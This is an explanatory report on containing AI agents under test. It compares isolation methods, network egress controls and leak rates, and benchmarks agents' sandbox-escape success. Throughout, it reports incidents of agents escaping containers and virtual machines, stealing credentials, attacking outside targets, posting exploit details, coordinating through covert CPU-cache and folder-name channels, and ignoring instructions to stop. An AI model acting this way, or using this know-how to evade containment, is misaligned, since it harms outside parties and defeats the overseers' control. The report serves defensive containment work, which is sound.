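When both ratings are high, the rule probably understates the danger. It gives the same tier as when only one is high, but each risk increases the other, because a capable agent can use a stolen credential to get out and a foothold outside to steal more. Tier 3 is therefore a minimum in this case. A tester who can't separate the agent from the valuable contents should consider not running the test.

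The subject of a test is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. A mock social media site, for example, holds very little of value. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post on such a site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time that way. It was then rewarded for doing so.

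### The comparison with biosafety levels

Biologists settled a similar question long ago by matching containment mainly to the organism being handled. US laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. At level 4, they handle Ebola and similarly deadly organisms in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Ebola would require level 4 even in a laboratory with nothing valuable in it, because the containment is there to protect people from the virus.

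The level also depends on what the staff do with the organism. Level 2 is generally enough for handling blood samples that contain HIV, but growing the virus in large or concentrated amounts calls for level 3. An agent can similarly be rated as configured, since a short run is like a small sample and thousands of long runs are like a large culture.

The comparison fails in some important ways, however. Unlike a virus, an agent searches for gaps in its containment and can tell other agents what it finds. Later agents will be better at this, so containment that works today may fail next year, whereas a filter that stops a virus today will still stop it then. An agent can also steal a key stored in the environment and use it to get out. Because a virus can't do this, laboratories can treat theft largely as a separate problem, under the heading of biosecurity, but an AI tester has to consider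 the contents and the agent together.

Biologists also know most of their organisms from decades of infections and experiments, but a new model has no such record. The closest parallel is an unfamiliar organism, which a careful laboratory handles at a higher containment level until it knows more. An unreleased model would likewise start with a high rating and move to a lower one only if the tests justified it.

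### Would clear rules and a correct setup have been enough?

Anthropic suggested in July that some remedies might be simple. It thought Claude would probably not have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. If so, an environment full of fictional companies might need only a competent setup and a well-written prompt.

Later evidence on prompts is mixed. An explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely, but reminders soon lost their effect on Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that UK AISI's warnings about a real target did not lower the attack rate, even when repeated.

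These were corrections in the middle of a run, though, and Anthropic suggested setting clear rules from the start. Its own simulated tasks come closer to testing that, because they had a stated scope and could not be solved within it. They show that a clear scope is not enough for every model. Mythos 5 still took severely harmful actions in most of those runs, and the newer models did so in about a third, although an auditor was provoking them.

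Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It is less clear what a "correct setup" would have meant for UK AISI and OpenAI, whose environments were connected more or less as intended. In those two cases, the design itself was too weak to contain the agents.

### Would better-aligned models matter more?

OpenAI has published evidence for putting behaviour first. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). In preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI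 gives to research models under evaluation.

This is a very large effect for an easy change. The change may also interfere with the test less than switching the filters back on, because an agent prompted to stay within bounds may still be able to solve the task. Testers should probably adopt something like it wherever they can.

The containment needed after the reduction still depends on the starting rate. Suppose one run in ten tries to compromise something out of scope. A 100-fold reduction makes that one in 1,000, so a series of 10,000 runs would still include about ten attempts. To keep the chance of any failure in the series below 0.1%, the example limit for tier 3, the barriers could let through no more than about one attempt in 10,000. Without the better prompt, the limit would be about one in a million. The prompt therefore loosens the requirement on the barriers 100-fold, but they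 are still needed. This calculation assumes independent runs, which OpenAI's were not.

It is also uncertain how well good behaviour carries over from one situation or model to another. When Anthropic replayed the moment Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. But when it replayed the moment its research model began attacking neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

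Newer models don't reliably behave better, either. Anthropic's have improved since Mythos 5, but UK AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others install. A tester can't know in advance whether an unreleased model will behave better or worse than earlier ones.

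### Is containment a losing battle?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, who called it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments. Cotra argued that even if a developer hardens its sandboxes, its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look just as hard for holes. Cotra wants minimum standards, rules that apply to everyone, and a new science for producing models that are not motivated to cheat.

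This is a good argument against relying on containment alone, but not for weakening it, since more capable agents with the same motives would make a weak sandbox even more dangerous. The argument applies better to a complicated service that agents may use, such as a package server, than to a connection that doesn't exist. The service probably has more flaws for a better agent to find. The missing connection has none, although testers still have to confirm that it is missing and that no other system provides a way around.

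The organisations disagree less than the debate suggests. UK AISI says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic says that secure infrastructure will only be one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave properly when the others fail. Both can be right if the people responsible for each layer assume that the other may fail. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to work on over the next month.

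### Facts, and who carries the risk

Better experiments could settle much of this. OpenAI could test whether its 100-fold reduction holds on other tasks and with more capable models. Anthropic could test whether a clear scope and a working way to quit prevent attacks in full runs as well as in edited replays. Developers could measure how often supposedly closed environments are actually open.

Experiments can't settle how much risk testers should be allowed to impose on strangers. When UK AISI judged open internet access acceptable, it accepted a risk partly on behalf of software maintainers who had never heard of the test. One argument for doing so is that the public benefits from knowing what a model can do before its release. But that benefit is spread thinly over everyone, while any harm falls on whichever company or person the agent happens to find. Two people who agree on every fact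 could therefore disagree about whether one attack on an outsider in 10,000 runs is acceptable. Someone who weighs total harm against total benefit might accept that rate, while someone who thinks strangers should not bear a risk they never agreed to might reject it.

Hugging Face had to defend itself against agents running with reduced safeguards. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the safeguards on commercial AI models hindered that defence. They add that US federal law does not require developers to report incidents with internal models, and that this incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds of the relevant state laws. The Record reports that the disclosures have raised questions about liability. As long as those questions are open and disclosure is voluntary, outsiders may bear the loss without learning that a test caused it.

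## How strong are the methods that separate an agent from its host?

Each of the three tiers needs a different barrier between the agent and its host. If that barrier fails, the agent gains access to the host's files, credentials and network connection, and often to those of every other test running there.

A method's strength depends mainly on how much the agent's code still shares with the host, because a flaw in anything shared could let the agent escape. Methods that share less are usually slower, use more memory or are less convenient. In 2026, agents broke through some barriers that testers had considered strong, so some older advice on choosing a method is out of date.

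### Limits on ordinary programs

The lightest method runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host, while the operating system limits what they can access. The programs lose very little speed. Coding agents on laptops, such as Cursor's, often work this way. Cursor's agent can write to the open project and a temporary folder, but it needs the user's approval to write anywhere else or use the network. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a guide to these methods, this setup cut interruptions by roughly 40% compared with approving every command.

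The agent still shares the kernel and almost everything else with the host, and Cursor's agent can read most of the disk. An agent that raises its own privileges may be able to bypass the limits altogether.

An agent can also get secrets from other programs on the same machine. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that earlier versions of the model searched the data that Linux keeps about running programs. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, including some for messaging services and source control. They occasionally tried to get around an obstacle even after receiving instructions from the surrounding software not to.

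These limits are useful for an agent that is mostly helpful and sometimes careless, but they are a poor way to contain one that is trying to escape.

### Why a shared kernel is the weak point of containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes on the machine. The host's kernel creates that view, and programs in the container send their requests directly to that kernel. Linux accepts roughly 340 kinds of request, called system calls, and handles them with tens of millions of lines of code. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of these calls. A flaw in the code that handles any of the other 300 or so could give an agent control of the host and every container on it.

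MITRE, a US research organisation, considers containers generally weaker than virtualization, though they reduce performance less. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022) quotes Microsoft as saying that the only Windows containers that provide a security boundary are those isolated by a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from their host.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, also considers a standard container generally too weak a boundary on its own, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). The NCSC recommends hypervisor isolation as a minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges and network access that the work doesn't need. Much of the open-source software for AI agents nevertheless runs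 on plain Docker containers, because they are fast and compatible with almost everything.

Many containers fail without any flaw in the kernel. For example, developers sometimes turn on Docker's "privileged" mode so they can nest a second sandbox inside a container. This adds one layer of isolation but removes several others, including the filter on system calls, and the result is arguably weaker than an ordinary container.

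OpenAI's o1 model found a similar mistake in 2024. During a capture-the-flag test, it discovered that it could reach the control interface of the container software on the evaluation host, and it used the interface to start its own containers and read protected files. The case, which OpenAI described in o1's system card, was an early sign that an agent might attack the test environment when it could reach more than the intended puzzle.

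### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how often agents can escape from containers. They put each container inside a virtual machine and placed a flag on that machine, outside the container. An agent that retrieves the flag has escaped the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the real host.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a planted flaw that security researchers had already documented. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs containers, and six the kernel. An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 1 tasks usually involve an obvious configuration mistake. A specialist should need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task and one or two hours for a level 5 task.

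In the original experiment, nine models attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per trial. The prompt included an instruction to escape the container but didn't specify which flaw to look for. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The strongest models solved every task at levels 1 and 2 and succeeded in about 40% of their trials at level 3. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

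According to the paper's main text, no model succeeded at level 4 or 5, but the detailed results show Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding in two of five trials on one level 5 task. The discrepancy may be due to an easier flaw that the researchers had accidentally left in that task, which Opus 4.5 found during development.

That was one of four unintended routes that models found while the researchers were building the benchmark. In two of the others, agents reached the virtual machine from the container over the internal network and logged in with its default login details. Specialists in containment had set up these machines and still left them with default logins.

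### The benchmark two months later

Newer models soon made most of the tasks look easy. Marchand and colleagues added results for several of them, this time with a limit of 100 million tokens. The percentages below are shares of valid trials:

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
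| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

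Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed 14 of its 90 trials, and in all 14 the sandbox crashed during the model's escape attempt. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would draw attention and end the agent's access. This scoring is fair, but because all its failures were crashes, the benchmark no longer shows much about what Mythos Preview is unable to do.

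The paper gives more than one overall score for Opus 4.5, and the choice of score affects how quickly escape rates appear to have risen. Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 trials, which is 49% of the 90 planned and 52% of the 84 that produced a valid result. The paper also reports 56% as a share of samples, but that figure matches the share of tasks Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). Opus 4.5 can therefore be compared fairly with Mythos Preview by tasks solved at least once (56% against 100%) or by valid trials (52% against 84%).

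The new models also had 40 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement comes from longer runs. In the original experiment, success rose steadily each time the token limit was multiplied, which means a sandbox that survives a short test may fail in a longer one.

Some low scores reflect a model's unwillingness more than its inability. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, well below the older GPT-5, but it gave up early in 92% of its failed trials and often asked for proof of authorisation. Testers should not rely on this reluctance, since a different prompt or further training could remove it.

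Telling the models which flaw to look for roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Agents that share discoveries, as OpenAI's did through their message board, could give each other the same kind of help.

The most recent models in the published results are GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Later models are probably at least as good at escaping, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

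### What the benchmark leaves out

All 18 tasks contain a known flaw, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a patched, correctly configured container holds. *SandboxBench*, a separate benchmark from Inspect Evals, includes one default container with no planted flaw, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from it. This result covers only one model from 2025, but it suggests that careful configuration stopped agents of that generation.

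The agents also faced no monitoring and had no reason to hide. In a real test, an alert might stop an agent partway through if somebody responds to it. Marchand and colleagues also excluded attacks on the hypervisor, so a perfect score does not mean a model can break out of a virtual machine.

The agents were prompted to escape, so their behavior doesn't show how often they would try without being told. The OpenAI agent that took over the virtual machine around its sandbox in July had no such instruction.

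Anthropic's system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. That instruction explains only some of what happened. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher.

Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic emphasises that the model had not shown that it could reach its own weights, which were on a separate system, or any of the company's internal services. This separation limited what the escape could expose, regardless of the sandbox's quality.

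### User-space kernels

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the agent's programs and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. It handles about 200 kinds of system call on its own and makes only about 70 kinds to the host. A further program handles access to files, so even gVisor's kernel can't open them directly.

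Under gVisor, the agent and the host still share the real kernel, but the agent can reach much less of it. To escape, an agent would normally have to exploit one flaw to take over gVisor's kernel and then another in the limited set of calls that the host accepts. A bug in how Linux handles files, for instance, might expose every Docker container on a machine but leave gVisor unaffected. gVisor has had security flaws of its own, but it has far less code to check than Linux and is written in a language that prevents many common memory errors.

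gVisor intercepts every system call, which takes time. Short scripts and ordinary tests usually run well enough, but programs that constantly read and write files can slow down noticeably. Some software also needs system calls that gVisor does not provide. SandboxEscapeBench has no tasks for gVisor, so the case for using gVisor depends more on its design than on measured attacks by agents.

WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a restricted environment, removes system calls altogether, so a program can use only the functions that the host supplies. WebAssembly starts quickly and needs little memory, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to install packages and use a full Linux command line.

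### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, and the processor keeps the machine's memory apart from the host's. An agent can take over that kernel completely without gaining control of the host. Linux has a built-in hypervisor called KVM. Another program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the virtual machine's disk, network card and other devices.

MicroVMs use the same hardware separation with as few of these devices as possible. Firecracker, which Amazon created to run thousands of small jobs on one server, leaves out features such as direct access to graphics processors. QEMU, a much larger monitor, supports more devices and kinds of software, but each extra device adds code that an agent might attack. A test that needs a graphics processor may therefore have to use a full virtual machine or give up some isolation.

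Either kind uses more memory than a container and takes longer to start. A microVM can boot in milliseconds, but the overhead adds up over thousands of runs. Testers can reduce it by preparing one machine, saving its state and starting each run from a copy.

A virtual machine still has connections to its host that are easy to overlook. It depends on the hypervisor, the monitor, the host kernel code that handles its traffic and the physical processor. Many set-ups also share a folder with the host for convenience. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw in Claude Cowork that let an agent leave its virtual machine and read or change files anywhere on the user's Mac. To exploit it, they connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that the flaw affected about 500,000 users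 before Anthropic fixed it.

A shared folder can let an agent escape even when all the software works as designed. Docker warns that an agent with write access to a developer's project can change files that run automatically on the host when the developer saves a version, builds the program or opens the project. Docker's alternative gives the agent a private copy inside the microVM, and the agent's changes don't reach the host until the developer fetches them. Someone still has to review the changes before running them. In an automated test, the harness can usually copy the results out to a fresh sandbox and delete the old one.

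### Agents against virtual machines

In early 2026, a virtual machine still looked like a safe way to contain even a very capable agent. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a production virtual machine monitor that let a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory. But according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a summary of the findings, the model could not turn the flaw into a working attack, partly because the monitor's design limited what it could do.

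By August, another model could. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The agent had a login on the virtual machine and permission to download software and read source code. CyberInsider adds that its goal was to read a flag file on the host. It worked for hours without help and escaped three times, after successive attempts to strengthen the system:

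| State of the host | What the agent used |
| --- | --- |
| Missing recent updates | Flaws that researchers had recently disclosed in the host's kernel |
| Fully updated | Publicly known bugs whose fixes had not reached the standard packages, or that nobody had classified as security problems |
| QEMU and its supporting software rebuilt from the latest source | Several zero-days |

SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that the final attack combined three zero-days with a flaw in KVM whose fix had not yet reached the host's version of Linux. Installing every available update is necessary but doesn't guarantee much, because an agent can read about a fix before the corrected package is released.

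This was one model on one machine, which isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. The agent also started with a login on the virtual machine, while under the NCSC's arrangement it would have had to break out of a container first. The agent could also download code and research papers, which a closed network would have prevented. Still, the result shows that an agent can escape from an updated virtual machine.

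The first escape used a flaw called Januscape, which had been in Linux since 2010. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that most standard systems never run the affected code, but nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, still uses it. A tester who doesn't need nested virtualization should switch it off, even though a fix now exists. Old code that few people use may have had little review, and agents have made it much easier for both attackers and defenders to review.

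Even a smaller monitor gives little protection if the host kernel behind it is vulnerable. In October 2026, researcher Paulos Yibelo, whose team used GPT-5.6 Sol, turned a different Linux flaw into a complete escape from Firecracker. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the flaw was in the host kernel's code for handling network traffic from virtual machines, not in Firecracker or KVM.

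Yibelo ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without its jailer, a tool that restricts what Firecracker can do. With the jailer, an attacker who took over Firecracker would have had less access to the host. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services. Companies that run their own hosts had to install a new kernel and restart, because the flaw could not be fixed from inside a virtual machine.

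The bounties reported in Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) roughly indicate what such escapes used to be worth. Yibelo received $50,000 from Vercel, the cloud company that ran the contest, while Google paid $250,000 for Januscape. Bounties don't measure the cost of an attack, and critics called Yibelo's far too low. But anyone who estimated a virtual machine's work factor from how few people could break it should now redo the estimate.

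### Separate machines and shared processors

Agents in separate virtual machines can leak information to each other without escaping those machines. OpenAI tested this by putting agents in separate microVMs on the same hosts, with no network connection or shared writable files, and asking them to exchange made-up secrets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that they succeeded. One agent changed how quickly the processor could fetch certain data, and the other measured the delays.

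This is the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI's agents also communicated through the timing of shared storage, competition for processor time and a cache of security certificates. In most of the tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method. Most of the channels were slow. They would be useless for stealing model weights, which are enormous, but could be enough to steal a password or a signing key.

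The tester can remove the processor channel by giving each sensitive test its own physical machine. Cloud users can do this too, since, as Wheeler (2014) points out in *Cloud Security*, cloud computing does not require virtualization and can be built from physically separate machines. Separate machines may still share storage, a network and management systems, so a flaw in any of those could connect them again.

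Dedicated hardware costs more because nobody else can use its idle capacity. Its main benefit is that an agent escaping the virtual machine finds only what the tester left on that one host. This benefit disappears if the host has a credential for managing the rest of the cluster.

### Disconnecting the machine

The strongest separation is a machine with no wired or wireless network connection. An agent on that machine can't get out through a flaw in a package server or a remote login service. It could still get out through things people carry in and out, such as storage devices, or through the people themselves.

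Disconnection is especially awkward for testing AI agents because the model usually runs on its developer's servers. The tester has to either bring the model's weights inside or keep one connection open for the model's messages. Bringing the weights inside puts a very sensitive resource in the same room as the agent, though preferably on a different machine. An outside tester would also have to persuade the developer to hand over the weights.

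If a machine is disconnected, someone has to move updates, packages and results by hand and check them each time. Any task that depends on a live service has to use an imitation of it. Disconnection makes sense for a small number of very dangerous tests, but hardly for tens of thousands of runs a day.

### What each method can guard now

The table gives a judgement based on this evidence, using the sensitivity and capability ratings from the two-rating rule. It covers anything on the host or reachable from it, and assumes that the tester has installed updates and configured everything correctly.

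| Method | With an agent of low capability | With an agent of high capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on ordinary programs | Files that the tester can easily restore | Nothing |
| Container | Low-sensitivity resources | Nothing on its own, but useful as an inner layer |
| gVisor | Moderate-sensitivity resources | Low-sensitivity resources at most |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | Moderate-sensitivity resources | Low-sensitivity resources at most |
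| Virtual machine on dedicated hardware | High-sensitivity resources | High-sensitivity resources kept on other machines, if the network holds |
| Disconnected machine | High-sensitivity resources | High-sensitivity resources kept outside |

The judgement about virtual machines with highly capable agents is the most debatable. A hardened microVM, with a container inside and no network device, is probably much stronger than the machine that Trail of Bits tested, and cloud companies still rely on microVMs to keep customers apart. But a tester who relies on one is trusting it not to have the kind of flaw that agents have become good at finding, when moving the valuable resources to another machine is often easy.

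The earlier argument for two barriers is a reason to put a container inside the microVM, especially since an agent without control of the microVM's kernel has fewer ways to attack the host. Docker's own sandboxes omit this inner barrier. The agent can obtain administrator rights inside its microVM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. Developers often need those rights, but a tester with a more capable agent may want to withhold them.

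For the online shop's coding agent, which is rated moderate, an updated microVM on a rented host is probably enough. The host should contain no customer data or company credentials. The microVM does not stop the payment code from leaking, because the agent needs that code inside the sandbox and could send it out over any connection the shop leaves open.

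## How should network access and supporting services be restricted?

With the host settled, the online shop must still decide which network connections its agent can use. A tester can allow none, some, or all of the agent's outgoing traffic (egress).

### From no network to an open one

The strictest option is a sandbox with no network. In Hawk, METR can run the agent's code in a virtual machine that has no network card, while the harness passes commands in by a separate route. A tester can also remove network access from just one part of an environment. For example, the container that holds the hidden tests can have no network connection, even to the agent's container.

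A slightly looser option permits one connection, to the model's API, the interface through which software sends text to a model. The sandbox doesn't need this connection if the harness calls the model from outside, unless the software under test also calls a model, as the shop's does. This option is now Anthropic's default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. It also asks them to keep the API keys outside the environment. Anthropic says it follows the same rules.

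An agent that can reach only one API can still use it to send data out. It can put anything in a prompt, and if a hostile instruction supplies someone else's API key, the data may end up in that person's account. When Hawk's proxy holds the key for a site, it replaces any key the agent sends in the usual place, but METR warns that a key elsewhere in the request still gets through.

Many tasks also need software packages. The tester can copy these into the sandbox before the run, or put them on a server that has no outside connection. OpenAI's package mirror instead fetched packages from the internet when an agent asked for them. An offline copy suits the shop, whose payment software uses a known list of packages. But it goes out of date, and it is less suitable for open-ended tasks because, as UK AISI points out, it's hard to predict which tools a model will need.

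An allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may reach, and a proxy outside the sandbox blocks all others. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outbound traffic as one of three mandatory protections for coding agents. It also recommends that sandboxes look up domain names only through trusted DNS servers, because an agent can hide data in the names it looks up.

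The protection an allowlist gives depends on its details. Hawk's proxy matches names exactly, so allowing example.com does not allow api.example.com. It blocks connections to private addresses, which might belong to the tester's own network. It allows only the kinds of request that programs use for reading to most permitted sites, with at most one byte of content. An agent can therefore copy a repository from GitHub but can't upload one.

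These limits matter because the most useful destinations are often sites where anyone can publish. Docker's *Policies* describes a "balanced" setting that permits services including package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. UK AISI's agents misused GitHub, and Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI. A list of reputable sites would have permitted both actions unless it also blocked uploads.

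Even a read-only request can carry data, because the agent chooses what to write in the web address. A 256-bit key takes 64 characters, which fit easily into one address. Retrieving the key from the site may then be difficult, but a tester shouldn't rely on that. An allowlist is best for contents that could leak without serious harm.

The loosest option is open access with monitoring. Hawk can give a sandbox access to the whole internet while still blocking METR's own infrastructure. In one configuration, a proxy logs the host, port and number of bytes for each connection, although the log can lose records. Other configurations have no proxy, so they don't produce this log.

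Monitoring is hardest in cyber tests, where open internet access is also most tempting. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the logs of these tests are full of attacks, because attacking is the task, and that most existing tools flag legitimate attacks too. The real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic will consider internet access for an evaluation of an unreleased model only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

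| Option | Guarded resources it suits | Main way out that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Model weights and credentials that open other systems | The host |
| Model API only | Private code and data that the model's developer may see | The API |
| Offline copy of packages | Private code and data, when the task needs extra software | The server with the copy, if other systems share it |
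| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Public code, invented records and single-run tokens | The permitted sites and the proxy |
| Monitored open access | Nothing secret | Almost any site |

If the agent is highly capable, outside systems are guarded resources too. Open network access does nothing to keep the agent away from them, and an allowlist is only as secure as the proxy and the permitted sites.

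### Transitive access

The route that OpenAI's agents took in July is the simplest kind of transitive access:

sandbox → package mirror → internet

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can. GitLab notes that people usually write allowlists by asking what data could leave through each entry, but that they should also ask what each entry can connect to.

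Agents took a longer route on 19 July. They went from the package server to the software that managed a cluster, and from there obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems. Lampson's transitivity rule would have applied to every step.

A calculation shows why each service has to meet the sandbox's own standard. Suppose a sandbox has a 0.1% chance of failing during a series of runs, which is the limit suggested for tier 3. It can reach five services, and for each one there is a 1% chance that an agent takes it over. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

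1 − 0.999 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

A combined failure rate of about 5% for the sandbox and its five services is 50 times the 0.1% limit, and a perfect sandbox would lower it only to 4.9%. To keep the total below the limit, the sandbox and the services would each need a failure rate of about 0.017%. Removing a service is usually easier than reducing its failure rate that far.

If a package server can't be removed, GitLab recommends blocking functions that ordinary downloads don't use, such as administration. It also recommends letting the server connect out only to the registries it copies from. This second measure is probably more valuable because it can still work after an agent has taken over the server, provided a separate firewall enforces it. The agent could still reach the registries, so the firewall or another proxy should also block uploads to them.

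A shared service also connects sandboxes to each other. After the outage in early July, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to the package server. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages for each other in the server's folder names. Hawk reduces this risk by running a separate proxy for each sample (one attempt at a task).

The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, who called the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". That is too strong for OpenAI's research as a whole, since some workloads needed to install packages. But OpenAI later removed the package server from its research container system, so it evidently could make other arrangements.

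### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all its research containers into microVMs and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. Its longer-term design allows connections only to approved destinations and limits indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

The stricter tier has two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster, but the July incident shows their limits. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection but allowed traffic to the package server, and a second layer with the same exception would also have failed. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed code can still reach.

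The new design also aims to stop workloads and any services that agents have taken over from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A network rule offers little protection if an agent can get the authority to rewrite it. For the same reason, the two layers need different administrator credentials, or an agent that stole one set could open both layers.

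The cached internet service that OpenAI is keeping needs the most watching. OpenAI provided an earlier service of this kind, WebCache, for access to internet content, but in May agents reached the internet through it and published on Hugging Face's site. They found six Hugging Face tokens that people had exposed online and used them to create a repository and a small web relay there.

Under the new rules, research outside the stricter tier needs case-by-case approval to use the cached service, including for live fetching. Fetching live pages on request gives transitive access by design, whereas a store of saved pages is close to an offline copy. OpenAI is also monitoring approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes.

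### How quickly secrets leak

If a connection has to stay open, a tester can limit how much data leaves through it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such limits around the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at a restricted rate, and the company would have a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

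The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate. A 256-bit key at one bit per second takes 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which at the same rate would take about 250,000 years. The table adds the shop's 50,000 customer records, assuming 200 bytes for each:

| Outgoing rate | 256-bit key | Customer records (10 megabytes) | Model weights (1 terabyte) |
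| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit every 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 25 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 2.5 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 80 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | Under a microsecond | Under a second | 2.2 hours |

The three slowest rates come from the Orange Book, the US standard that defined the classes from C2 to A1. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, it was first published in 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it with a few changes in December 1985. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers a rate below one bit per second acceptable in most settings.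 Where possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

These thresholds are far too high for protecting credentials. A channel running at the highest rate acceptable under the Orange Book would leak a key in about four minutes. At one bit every ten seconds, the rate at which auditing should begin, an agent could send out 14 keys in ten hours, which is about the length of the shortest run in Anthropic's incidents.

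Limits on outgoing volume therefore protect model weights but not credentials. No useful connection is slow enough to stop a 256-bit credential from getting out, so a tester has to keep the credential out of the sandbox or make sure it is useless outside it. A very tight limit would delay the theft of customer records by days or years, but an ordinary one would hardly delay it.

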